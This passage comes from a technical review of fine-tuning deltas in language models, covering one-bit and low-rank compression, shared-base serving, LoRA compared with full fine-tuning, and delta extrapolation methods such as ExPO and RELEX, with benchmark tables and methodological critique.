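| Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Following instructions | 39.37 | 83.18 | 71.92 | 83.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | MATH | 64.15 | 92.25 | 20.95 | 91.40 |
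| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | MATH | 2.60 | 89.55 | 11.80 | 79.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | AIME 2024 | 0 | 44.17 | 0.83 | 23.83 |

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did far worse with the one-bit delta than with no delta. An inaccurate delta can therefore damage abilities the base model already had.

On average across the five models in the main comparison, one-bit quantisation lost 56% of the gain from fine-tuning and D-QRELO lost 6%. Delta-CoMe, an earlier method that applies SVD and stores the singular vectors at different precisions, lost 14%. *Skill Weaving* (2026), a later paper on modular fine-tuning, uses BitDelta, Delta-CoMe and D-QRELO as baselines for delta compression.

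The comparison with BitDelta is unfair because BitDelta had half as much storage as D-QRELO and seems to have been run without its tuning step. Its scores match those of untuned one-bit quantisation on all 12 tests in the main comparison, although tuning should have changed at least some of them. The results show that untuned signs are inadequate for these models, but not how well BitDelta would do with tuned scales, or with a second set of signs to match D-QRELO's storage. The comparison with Delta-CoMe is more informative because it had the same storage as D-QRELO.

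After compression with D-QRELO, the distilled Llama model kept 88% of its gain on MATH but only 54% on the harder AIME problems. Compressing the early layers usually did more harm than compressing the later ones, and the normalisation layers were unusually sensitive for their size. According to the paper, simpler methods should do nearly as well on small deltas.

### Serving many models from one base

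A company that offers many fine-tunes of the same model can keep one copy of the base in a graphics processor's memory and add a small delta for each fine-tune. For a one-bit delta, each layer computes

W_post x ≈ W_base x + αSx,

where S is the matrix of signs. The processor can handle the base part for all users' requests together and then add each user's own delta part.

This saves time as well as memory, because reading the weights usually takes longer than doing the arithmetic when a model generates a token. For 16 separate fine-tuned models, the processor reads 16 full sets of weights, but if the models share a base, it reads one full set plus 16 deltas that are each a sixteenth the size, or about two full sets in total. Liu and colleagues report that with 16 or more models, BitDelta was more than ten times as fast per user as running the models separately, but they projected the times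 for the separate models, which didn't fit in memory.

D-QRELO's measurements used fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory:

| Number of models | Memory, separate copies | Memory, shared base | Decoding time, separate copies | Decoding time, shared base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.8 GB | 20.9 GB | 63 ms | 45 ms |
| 4 | 63.1 GB | 26.9 GB | 129 ms | 52 ms |
| 8 | Did not fit | 38.9 GB | — | 67 ms |
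| 16 | Did not fit | 62.9 GB | — | 91 ms |

Developers can save more memory by quantising the base as well. Llama 2 Chat 7B with a one-bit delta scored 19.94 on GSM8K when its base was in 4 bits and 20.24 when its base was in 16 bits.

If users rarely request a particular fine-tune, the company can load the delta only when someone needs it. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov loaded a one-bit delta for Llama 3.1 8B in 0.80 seconds, compared with 2.08 seconds for the full fine-tuned model.

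Serving systems for LoRA already share a base in this way. They can run requests for different LoRA fine-tunes through the base model together, with each request using its own low-rank matrices (*DeltaServe*, 2026). One-bit deltas extend this to models whose developers trained all the weights. Liu and colleagues checked 2,307 models on a public leaderboard and found that fewer than 20% reported using LoRA alone.

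Public archives, however, need exact copies. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, report that Hugging Face, the largest host of open models, does not accept lossy compression for storage. By their count, fine-tuned models took up more than 99% of the space used by language models on the site. Their method compares the bits of each fine-tuned weight with those of the matching base weight and records where they differ. Most of the leading bits match, so the record compresses well. Combined with removing duplicates, this cut the storage needed for 1,742 models by 49.5%.

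The savings depend on the choice of base model. For five versions of Qwen2.5-3B, *TensorDex* (2026) reports a saving of 29% when the system compared each version with the original pretrained model, and 47% when it used the closest available model.

### How little is one bit?

The "one bit" in the BitDelta paper's subtitle, "Your Fine-Tune May Only Be Worth One Bit", is one bit per weight. For 7 billion weights, the signs alone take up 875 megabytes. Actual files are larger because BitDelta leaves some parts of the model in 16 bits. The one-bit delta for Llama 3.1 8B takes up 2,974 megabytes, of which the signs account for about 870. Nearly all the rest is the two large matrices that convert between tokens and vectors.

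Many fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than this. The LIMA assistant was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. Even at 5,000 characters each, they would come to about 5 megabytes. Storing one sign for each of the model's 65 billion weights would take more than 8 gigabytes, over 1,600 times as much.

Anyone with the base model, the data, the training code and the random seed could in principle repeat the run and get the same delta, so the delta can't contain more information than these inputs. Most of those 8 gigabytes must therefore be determined by the base model and the training procedure. The success of one-bit compression doesn't show that fine-tuning teaches a model little, because the signs alone could hold the whole dataset many times over.

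Deltas can also be compressed to less than one bit per weight. UltraDelta, described earlier, compressed the deltas of eight image classifiers by a factor of 133, to about 0.12 bits per weight, not counting the positions of the kept entries. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* reports that average accuracy fell only from 91.0% to 90.7%.

Updates can be much smaller if developers restrict them before training. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers in a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters. The model reached 91% on GSM8K with an update of 26 bytes, less than a thirty-millionth of the size of a one-bit delta. That isn't enough space to write out the solution to one problem, so nearly all of the skill must already have been in the base model. This is much stronger evidence than pruning or one-bit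 compression that training can unlock existing abilities. But it applies to reinforcement learning on this kind of task. In the same paper, SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance.

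## Low-rank deltas, by truncation and by training

Cutting a fine-tuned model's delta down to a few directions after training often damages the model. This seems odd, because developers regularly get good results from LoRA, which limits the delta to a few directions from the start.

### Truncating a finished delta

Truncation keeps the largest rank-one pieces from the SVD and drops the rest. The small example delta has two pieces, with squared singular values of 24 and 12. Keeping only the first leaves both rows equal to (2, −2, 2, 0), which preserves two thirds of the delta's squared size. No other rank-one matrix is closer to the original. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the truncated delta adds (6, 6), while the full delta adds (8, 4).

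The error from truncation depends on the input. Both versions add (2, 2) for the input (1, 1, 1, 1). For (1, 1, 0, −2), the original adds (6, −6) and the truncated version adds nothing, because this input lies entirely along the direction that truncation removed.

Each piece of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 4,096 numbers for its inputs and 4,096 for its outputs. At 16 bits per number, 128 pieces take up as much space as one bit per weight. If the delta's entries were independent and normally distributed, keeping 128 pieces would leave an error of about 89% of the delta's squared size, compared with 36% for the one-bit method. By this measure, truncation does better only if the delta is concentrated in a few directions.

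Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 2 Chat 7B. "Tuned" means that they adjusted the compressed delta to match the fine-tuned model's outputs:

| Delta | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.96 | 13.57 | — |
| Complete | 45.32 | 22.74 | 6.56 |
| One bit, untuned | 41.10 | 18.27 | 6.31 |
| One bit, tuned | 44.95 | 20.24 | 6.47 |
| Rank 128, untuned | 43.90 | 17.82 | 5.68 |
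| Rank 128, tuned | 43.32 | 11.83 | 5.85 |
| Rank 16, untuned | 42.57 | 7.13 | 4.73 |
| Rank 16, tuned | 42.42 | 5.05 | 4.99 |

On GSM8K, the rank-16 deltas and the tuned rank-128 delta scored lower than the base model alone. But before tuning, the rank-128 delta scored close to the one-bit delta on GSM8K and above it on TruthfulQA, so the tuning step accounts for much of the final gap between them.

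In that step, Liu and colleagues tuned only 224 numbers for the one-bit delta but about 320 million for the rank-128 delta, using the same small sample of web text for both. The low-rank delta may have overfitted to that text, which contained little mathematics. The untuned scores are therefore a better guide to what truncation itself removes.

### Giving the leading directions more detail

Delta-CoMe avoids a sharp cut-off by storing the leading singular vectors in more bits than the later ones. For example, 32 directions at 8 bits, 256 at 3 bits and 512 at 2 bits take up the same space as 128 directions at 16 bits. The delta then has rank 800 instead of 128, but each direction has some rounding error. Delta-CoMe lost 14% of the gain from fine-tuning in the D-QRELO tests described earlier.

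Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IMPART*, vary the density of the singular vectors instead. Their method first discards the smallest 60 to 80% of the directions. It then drops random entries from the remaining singular vectors, with a drop rate for the k-th direction of

pₖ = γ · (1 − (σₖ/σ₁)^C),

where σₖ is the k-th singular value, C is 0.5 or 1, and γ sets the overall compression. The first direction stays complete because σ₁/σ₁ is 1, and weaker directions lose more entries. The method then rescales the remaining entries by 1/(1−pₖ), as DARE does.

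The leading directions need this protection because random pruning is noisier on singular vectors than on the delta. Each entry of a rank-one piece is the product of an output entry and an input entry, and it survives only if both do. Its variance is therefore proportional to 1/(1−p)² − 1, which is 99 at a drop rate of p = 0.9, compared with 9 for DARE. When Yang and colleagues gave all the remaining directions the same drop rate, a mathematics model's GSM8K score fell from 60.20 to 0.

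The IMPART paper compares its method with DARE and plain truncation, with each method storing 1/32 as many numbers as the full delta. At that size, truncation keeps about 80 of the 5,120 directions in a typical square matrix of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

| Delta | WizardMath-13B, GSM8K | WizardMath-13B, MATH | WizardCoder-13B, HumanEval | Llama 2 Chat 13B, AlpacaEval | Average of ten tests |
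|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17.80 | 3.90 | 32.32 | 0.71 | 16.86 |
| Complete | 63.96 | 14.10 | 59.76 | 18.39 | 38.59 |
| DARE | 58.91 | 11.76 | 54.27 | 2.27 | 28.20 |
| Truncated | 56.25 | 7.94 | 57.32 | 8.45 | 30.10 |
| IMPART | 60.20 | 10.38 | 59.76 | 9.88 | 32.21 |

On average, truncation preserved 61% of the gain from fine-tuning, DARE 52% and IMPART 71%. Part of IMPART's lead may come from its extra settings, which Yang and colleagues chose using validation questions for each type of task.

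Truncation preserved much more of the gain from post-training on some tasks than on others. It kept 91% of WizardCoder's gain on HumanEval but only 44% of Llama 2 Chat's gain on AlpacaEval. Even within mathematics, it kept 83% of WizardMath's gain on school problems but 40% on the harder MATH problems. The smaller directions of a delta, which truncation discards, can therefore matter much more for some skills than for others.

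### Training a low-rank delta with LoRA

LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps the base weights fixed and writes each matrix's delta as a product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = s · BA.

For a base matrix with m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, so the product BA has rank at most r. The scale s is fixed and usually written α/r. A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base.

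For an m × n matrix, LoRA at rank r trains r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is 8,192 numbers at rank 1 and 131,072 at rank 16, compared with nearly 17 million for full fine-tuning. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives totals for Qwen2.5-7B of about 2.5 million at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32, or 0.03% and 1.1% of the model's weights.

The idea behind LoRA comes partly from work on intrinsic dimension. In 2020, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta fine-tuned models by training only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random map turned into changes to all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the length of the shortest list that reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning, and they found that it was small for pretrained language models. According to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024), this finding led Edward Hu and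 colleagues to suggest that low-rank solutions also exist.

A delta that depends on few numbers doesn't necessarily have low rank. Multiplying a fixed random matrix by a single trained number gives a delta with full rank, while a rank-one delta for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can have more than 8,000 adjustable numbers. So intrinsic dimension made LoRA plausible but didn't predict what rank it would need.

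### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. One set of experiments used about 100,000 prompt-response pairs, and another used about 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the model's older skills.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that post-training uses at most gigabits of data, so updating a terabit of weights seems wasteful. Hugging Face's reproduction guide, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, reports that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning.

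mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* confirms the match for both SFT and reinforcement learning with Qwen3-4B and a small dataset. The SFT experiments used 6,400 examples. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses the same rate for both would put LoRA at a disadvantage.

The amount of data explains part of the disagreement between the two main studies. At rank 16, LoRA trains about 40 million parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model. Continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens would provide 500 tokens per trained parameter, while a few thousand examples would provide far fewer. Batch size and the choice of layers also matter. According to chrisg777's summary of the Thinking Machines post, LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning with large batches at any rank, and works best when applied to the feed-forward layers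 as well as to attention.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same score while changing the model in different ways. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the two methods using RoBERTa on six classification tasks, where both methods reached equivalent accuracy. They also studied LoRA and full fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B for mathematics and programming.

For each matrix, the researchers took the ten leading singular directions after fine-tuning and compared each with every singular direction of the base matrix. If the highest cosine similarity was below a chosen threshold, they called the new direction an intruder dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction that mixes all the base directions equally has a similarity of 1/64 with each of them. An intruder is therefore a new mixture of base directions that has become one of the strongest directions in the fine-tuned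 matrix.

LoRA produced intruders in Llama 2 at ranks up to at least 256, but not at rank 2,048 when trained on mathematics. In RoBERTa, intruders appeared consistently at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, even at similarity thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. This fits the earlier finding that SFT turns the leading directions by 10 degrees or more, because a 10-degree turn still leaves a similarity of 0.98.

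A low-rank delta has to make its whole change through a few directions, so each direction probably needs a large singular value. The number of intruders also depends on the scale s. High-rank LoRA models had few intruders with s = 2, but models of every rank had them with s = 8/r. The models with s = 8/r also forgot more of what they had learned in pretraining, although their accuracy on the new task was the same.

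To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest one in each matrix. In a rank-256 LoRA fine-tune of Llama 2 on mathematics, reducing its strength to 30% lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and removed 33.3% of the forgetting. In a RoBERTa model trained to recognise duplicate questions, reducing it to 70% removed 33.2% of the forgetting without lowering accuracy. Shrinking a base direction of similar strength increased forgetting instead.

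This shows that the fine-tuned models didn't need their intruders at full strength. But the comparison doesn't establish that intruders are especially harmful for their size. An intruder comes mostly from the delta, so shrinking it moves the weights back towards the base, while shrinking one of the base's own directions moves them further away. A better control would shrink another part of the delta by the same amount.

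After training on one task, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, despite its intruder dimensions. The exceptions were runs with high learning rates, which had many intruder dimensions and forgot more. The result reversed when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, adding each finished LoRA delta to the weights before starting the next task. At every rank, LoRA then forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks showed the fastest forgetting. A LoRA model that matches a full fine-tune on its own task may therefore be a worse starting point for further training.

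### Reinforcement learning with very few numbers

Rank-one LoRA still trains millions of numbers, which is far more than some reinforcement learning tasks need. Morris and colleagues, whose 13-number update appeared earlier, built a smaller version called TinyLoRA. It changes each matrix by

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V hold the two largest pieces of the base matrix, and each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix, so the delta of each matrix has rank at most 2. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. All the matrices in the model can share these numbers, so 13 of them can control the changes throughout the network.

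For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results on harder mathematics are more informative than the 91% on GSM8K:

| Numbers trained | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks | Share of the full gain in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.6 | 40.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 74.6 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 76.6 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 100,352 | 78.0 | 54.6 | 96% |
| 7.6 billion | 78.2 | 55.2 | 100% |

The researchers took the first and last rows from an earlier study, so differences in the test set-up could affect the shares. This is a serious problem for GSM8K, where the untrained model's score is 76% in the paper's text but 88.2% in its results table. The gain from 13 numbers is about 15 points with the first figure and less than 4 with the second. SFT with 13 numbers scored 83%, which is a gain of 7 points with the first figure or a loss of 5 with the second.

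Morris and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the small amount of information in its training signal. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per answer. Their GSM8K run had 7,500 problems, with four answers to each in three rounds, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. A rank-one LoRA delta for the same model takes up about 5 megabytes in 16-bit numbers, far more than is needed to store that information. SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of the example answers, including details that don't help it solve the problem.

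The rewards can still carry far more than the 208 bits in a 13-number update, so this argument doesn't explain why such a small update works. Most of the skill must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that training mainly changed the style, for example by making the answers longer.

The results vary with the model in a way that fits this explanation. With 100 trained numbers, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters averaged 74% on GSM8K and a Llama model of the same size reached 60%. Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Larger models generally needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance. These experiments all used mathematics, so they don't show how small an update could teach a model new facts or a new language.

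### Should adapters avoid the principal directions?

*The Path Not Taken* uses its account of RLVR to explain why rank-one LoRA works. If effective updates are small and avoid the base model's leading directions, a low-rank adapter can approximate them, and freezing the base weights discourages larger changes. The paper predicts that adapters aimed at the leading directions should do badly in RLVR, even if they work well in SFT.

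It tests this with PiSSA, a form of LoRA that puts the r largest pieces of the base matrix in A and B and trains only those. The main test used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, trained on mathematics for 200 steps at ranks 8, 32 and 64 and three learning rates. PiSSA was no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at the higher learning rates. A second test on a Llama model also found no clear gain.

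The collapse may be due to step size. In ordinary LoRA, B starts at zero and A is small, so a small change to either has little effect on their product. PiSSA's matrices start with the largest components of the base weights, so the same learning rate can change the product much more. *How Low Can You Go* compares TinyLoRA with a related method at learning rates that produce equally large weight changes. Comparing PiSSA and LoRA the same way would separate the effect of direction from that of step size.

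Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRA*, designed an adapter for the weights that RLVR tends to change. They select base weights that are among the smallest 20% in the matrix or in a low-rank approximation of it, and set the rest to zero. The adapter starts from the 16 largest SVD pieces of this reduced matrix, while everything else stays frozen. These are their results for Qwen3-8B after RLVR on mathematics, with all the adapters at rank 16:

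| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlymMATH | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.33 | 11.67 | 71.20 | 9.75 | 76.83 | 54.32 |
| Full fine-tuning | 23.33 | 22.08 | 78.40 | 11.25 | 76.83 | 50.45 |
| LoRA | 19.58 | 19.58 | 75.60 | 10.75 | 81.10 | 52.13 |
| PiSSA | 22.50 | 20.42 | 74.40 | 11.75 | 71.95 | 48.74 |
| GeoRA | 23.75 | 21.67 | 78.00 | 12.75 | 82.93 | 53.73 |

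The first four tests cover mathematics, HumanEval covers programming, and IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions. GeoRA scored highest of the adapters on all six. PiSSA beat ordinary LoRA on three of the four mathematics tests, and on all four in a similar experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. This conflicts with the claim that adapting the leading directions doesn't help in RLVR. PiSSA's weakness was clearer on HumanEval and IFEval, where it lost more of the base model's ability than LoRA did.

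The differences in mathematics scores are small. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so PiSSA's lead of 2.9 points over LoRA on AIME 2024 is less than one problem on average. The scores for full fine-tuning on HumanEval and two other tests match the base model's to two decimal places, for both Qwen and Llama. This is very unlikely after training all the weights and may be a copying error, so we can't tell from the table whether GeoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning.

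Changing GeoRA's starting directions modestly lowered a smaller Qwen model's average mathematics score, from 25.41 with the usual start to 24.60 with random directions and 23.40 with the weakest directions of the reduced matrix. Avoiding strong directions is therefore not enough to make a good adapter.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the finished deltas overlap with the base model's strongest and weakest directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-8B, ordinary LoRA's overlap was 0.18 with each, which doesn't support the suggestion in *The Path Not Taken* that LoRA succeeds by avoiding the strong ones. All the adapters also changed the singular values far more than full RLVR did in earlier measurements by Shen and colleagues on the same kind of model. Spectral drift was about 0.1 for GeoRA and 0.24 for LoRA, compared with about 0.00001 for full RLVR. The training runs differed,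 but a gap that large suggests that learning through RLVR doesn't require keeping the spectrum almost unchanged.

TinyLoRA is further evidence that adapters aimed at the leading directions can learn in RLVR. It can only recombine the two leading directions of each base matrix, yet it recovered most of the gain from full reinforcement learning. Adapters of this kind may still need lower learning rates and may forget more.

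### Why truncation can fail where training succeeds

Truncation tests whether a particular delta still works without the directions that have the smallest singular values, while LoRA tests whether any low-rank delta works. The delta that LoRA training produces can be very different from the truncated one.

In the small example, suppose the only input that matters is (1, −1, 1, −1) and the layer needs to add (8, 4). The truncated delta adds (6, 6). The substitute delta from the start of this report, with the rows (2, −2, 2, −2) and (1, −1, 1, −1), also has rank one but adds exactly (8, 4). It is a worse approximation of the original delta as a whole, because it is wrong on other inputs. Truncated SVD can't produce it, because truncation uses only the delta and not the inputs the layer receives.

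The same reasoning applies to larger layers. If all the inputs that matter lie in a space of k dimensions, there is always a delta of rank k or less that has exactly the same effect on them as the full delta. To construct it, let Q be the matrix that leaves every vector in that space unchanged and removes any part of a vector outside it. For an input x in the space, Qx = x, so

(ΔW Q)x = ΔW x,

and the rank of ΔW Q can't exceed k. Real inputs don't fit perfectly into a small space, but a narrow task may come close.

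Full fine-tuning does little to favor such a compact delta. The training objective scores predictions regardless of the delta's rank, and many different deltas give the same predictions on the training data. Each token adds its own rank-one term to the gradient of a weight matrix, and Adam rescales every entry separately, which can strengthen directions that were weak in the gradient. This is consistent with the nearly full rank of the deltas that Mukherjee and colleagues measured.

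The directions in a finished delta also depend on one another. Full fine-tuning adjusts them together, so removing some leaves the others with values that no longer suit the model. LoRA trains its few directions to work without any others. Further training after truncation could in principle repair the damage. Liu and colleagues tried this, but they used general web text, so their experiment is a poor test of how much a truncated delta could recover with the original training data.

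Full reinforcement learning may produce more compact deltas than SFT. Zhang and colleagues report that the singular values of a full RLVR delta fall off quickly, with most of the delta's size in a few directions. They also cite Cai and colleagues, who found a single dominant direction early in training. Truncation might therefore do less harm to RLVR deltas than it did to Llama 2 Chat's. One could test this directly by truncating the delta from a full RLVR run and comparing the result with a LoRA of the same rank trained on the same data.

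## Scaling deltas and adding them together

Multiplying a delta ΔW by a number α changes its size but not its directions. As α grows from 0, the weights W_base + αΔW move along a straight line, interpolating between the base and the fine-tuned model until α = 1 and extrapolating beyond the fine-tuned model after that. If a test score peaks at an α below 1, training went too far along this line for that test, and if it peaks at an α above 1, training did not go far enough.

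### Extrapolating preference training

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, introduced an extrapolation method called ExPO. It starts from a model that has been through preference training, either DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback. The base is the SFT checkpoint from which that training started, so the delta contains only the preference stage. ExPO computes

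W_ExPO = W_post + β(W_post − W_SFT),

which is the same as using a scale of α = 1 + β. It needs no further training.

To choose β, the researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 and had the resulting models answer a set of development prompts. A separate reward model, which played no part in training any of the models, scored the answers, and the researchers kept the β with the highest average score. They tested twelve released models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline set of GPT-4 answers. Because GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate that corrects for this. These are five of the results:

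| Model | Win rate, original | Win rate, ExPO | Length-controlled, original | Length-controlled, ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | 15.4% | 23.0% | 21.2% | 25.7% |
| InternLM2 7B | 20.5% | 28.1% | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| InternLM2 20B | 36.1% | 46.2% | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, repeated DPO | 29.2% | 32.7% | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 10.2% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 14.0% |

All twelve models improved on both measures, with length-controlled gains of 0.3 to 4.5 points. The average gain was 4.4 points without length control and 2.1 with it, so about half of the raw gain seems to come from longer answers.

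In a controlled test, Zheng and colleagues trained the same SFT model with DPO on different fractions of a 61,000-pair preference dataset. The SFT model had a length-controlled win rate of 8.7%.

| Share of data used for DPO | DPO alone | DPO and extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

With extrapolation, the model trained on a fifth of the data beat the one trained on all of it. Choosing β required 1,000 extra development examples, but adding those examples to the DPO training data didn't close the gap.

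Zheng and colleagues warn that extrapolation also amplifies accidental features of the delta, especially a tendency to write longer answers. In the training data, the preferred answers averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. The model trained on 40% of the data began to write much longer answers at a very small β, without a lasting improvement in its reward score. The researchers suggest this model had learned to treat length as a shortcut. But the model trained on all the data should have had more opportunity to learn that shortcut, and extrapolation helped it more. Only one model was trained on each share of the data, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the pattern.

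If a larger α improves a model, the model is under-trained in the sense that it stopped short of the best point along its own direction. More training would not necessarily have reached that point. Raising the learning rate or training for more passes through the 20% sample improved the reward score, but it stayed below the best score from extrapolation. These longer or faster runs also gained less from extrapolation afterwards, probably because they had changed direction towards features such as length.

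### When a smaller scale works better

Tang and colleagues tried scales from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1, on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Interpolation did better than extrapolation on most of their eight tests. The exception was the instruction-following test IFEval, where extrapolation brought a large gain. Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B sometimes did better with the opposite choice from Llama on the same test.

This study and ExPO scaled different deltas, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Meta has not released the SFT checkpoint of Llama 3 8B Instruct, so Tang and colleagues measured the delta from the pretrained model. That delta includes the changes from SFT and every later stage, so reducing it weakens them all at once. Zheng and colleagues also tried extrapolating this kind of delta, from pretrained Mistral 7B to its first instruction-tuned version, and the reward score fell.

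The two studies also used different tests. AlpacaEval scores answers by whether a judge prefers them, while the tests used by Tang and colleagues include MMLU and HellaSwag, which measure knowledge and common sense. The pretrained model already has much of what MMLU and HellaSwag require, so moving back towards it may repair some damage from fine-tuning. Together, the studies suggest that a model can be under-trained on preferences and instruction following while its post-training as a whole has gone too far for other skills, in which case no single α is best for everything.

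SFT probably damages a model's general skills more than RLVR does, and scaling down the SFT delta might recover some of what was lost. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, trained Qwen3-8B on the same mathematics problems with both methods. SFT raised the average score on five mathematics tests by 16.0 points but lowered the average on seven general tests by 2.8. RLVR raised the mathematics average by 14.1 points and the general average by 0.75.

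Reinforcement learning can still cause severe losses if the reward ignores a skill. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model whose training against a judge's scores had badly damaged its ability to answer questions by quoting from a text. On the English version of one benchmark, the loss was 38 points. The developers tried two repairs along the line between this model and its parent:

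| Benchmark | Loss recovered at the midpoint | Loss recovered by extrapolating |
|---|---|---|
| XQuAD, English | 65.8% | −61.2% |
| XQuAD, Indian languages | 32.1% | −25.2% |
| IndicQA | 21.0% | −24.0% |
| XorQA, Indian languages | 46.1% | −34.6% |

The negative figures mean that extrapolation made the damage worse. At the midpoint, the model recovered between a fifth and two thirds of what was lost, so a skill can disappear quickly or slowly along the line even though the weights change at a constant rate. Further training by distillation recovered 84% on average, more than either repair.

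### Near-linear reinforcement learning runs

The checkpoints from an RLVR run can follow a surprisingly straight path through weight space. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a line to each weight's value over the course of training. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. In their main RLVR run, more than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, with typical values near 0.8. SFT on the same base model gave values around 0.4.

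A weight that changes by a random walk also fits a line to some extent, because each checkpoint includes all the earlier steps. The average R² for a random walk is about 0.44, so the SFT result is roughly what one would expect with no steady direction. The RLVR result is clearly higher.

Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement in 13 set-ups with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The RLVR paths stayed nearly straight with ten times the usual learning rate, with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, and when training started directly from a pretrained model. The researchers attribute the straightness to noise in the reward. RLVR rewards every token that led to a correct final answer, including the bad ones, so only patterns that recur in many successful answers build up over time. As a partial test, they added noise to SFT, and the median R² rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.58, then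 fell with still more noise.

The models' outputs also changed almost linearly, which is less obvious. Changing one layer alters the input to the next, so moving a distance α along the line gives

(W + αΔW)(x + αΔx) = Wx + α(ΔW x + W Δx) + α²ΔW Δx.

The last term grows with the square of α, so it would make the path curve, but it was very small in the layer that Wang and colleagues examined. Most of the change in that layer's output came from W Δx, the base weights applied to the change that earlier layers made to the input.

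If the path is straight, a developer can stop training early and extend the line. Wang and colleagues extended the line from the start of a run through step 300. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems peaked at about step 900, or three times the weight change at step 300, and then fell. To limit the error, they alternated between training and extrapolation. With 20 training steps followed by 100 extrapolated ones, the model passed 38% after 180 training steps, while the ordinary run took 1,100, or 6.1 times as many. To reach 40%, the reported schedule used equal numbers of training and extrapolated steps. It needed 900 training steps, and the ordinary run needed 1.6 times as many.

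### How far a run can be extrapolated

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first removes some of the noise. Its method, RELEX, writes each checkpoint's delta for a given matrix as one long list of numbers and uses SVD to find the single direction that best describes the series. It then fits a line to the distance travelled in that direction and extends the line. "Rank-1" in the paper's full title refers to this series of checkpoints. The change to a weight matrix can still have full rank, because the single direction is itself a whole matrix.

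The paper compares RELEX with simpler methods on three models after GRPO training on the MATH dataset. The first four rows of this table come from its main comparison, in which the extrapolation methods saw 15 to 20% of a 500-step run:

| MATH accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen3 4B Base | Qwen3 8B Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RLVR run | 71.5 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| ExPO | 67.7 | 82.7 | 85.5 |
| Line through two checkpoints | 70.4 | 82.8 | 87.2 |
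| RELEX | 71.6 | 85.6 | 87.4 |
| RELEX, from 50 steps to step 500 | 70.8 | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| RELEX, from 50 steps to step 1,000 | 66.3 | 78.3 | 22.7 |
| Base model | 48.2 | 64.0 | 73.9 |

RELEX nearly matched the full runs with a fraction of the training. Going from step 75 to step 500 enlarges the delta almost sevenfold, compared with a factor of at most 1.5 in the original ExPO tests. The main comparison is somewhat optimistic, though, because for each model it uses the number of observed steps that gave the best result at step 500.

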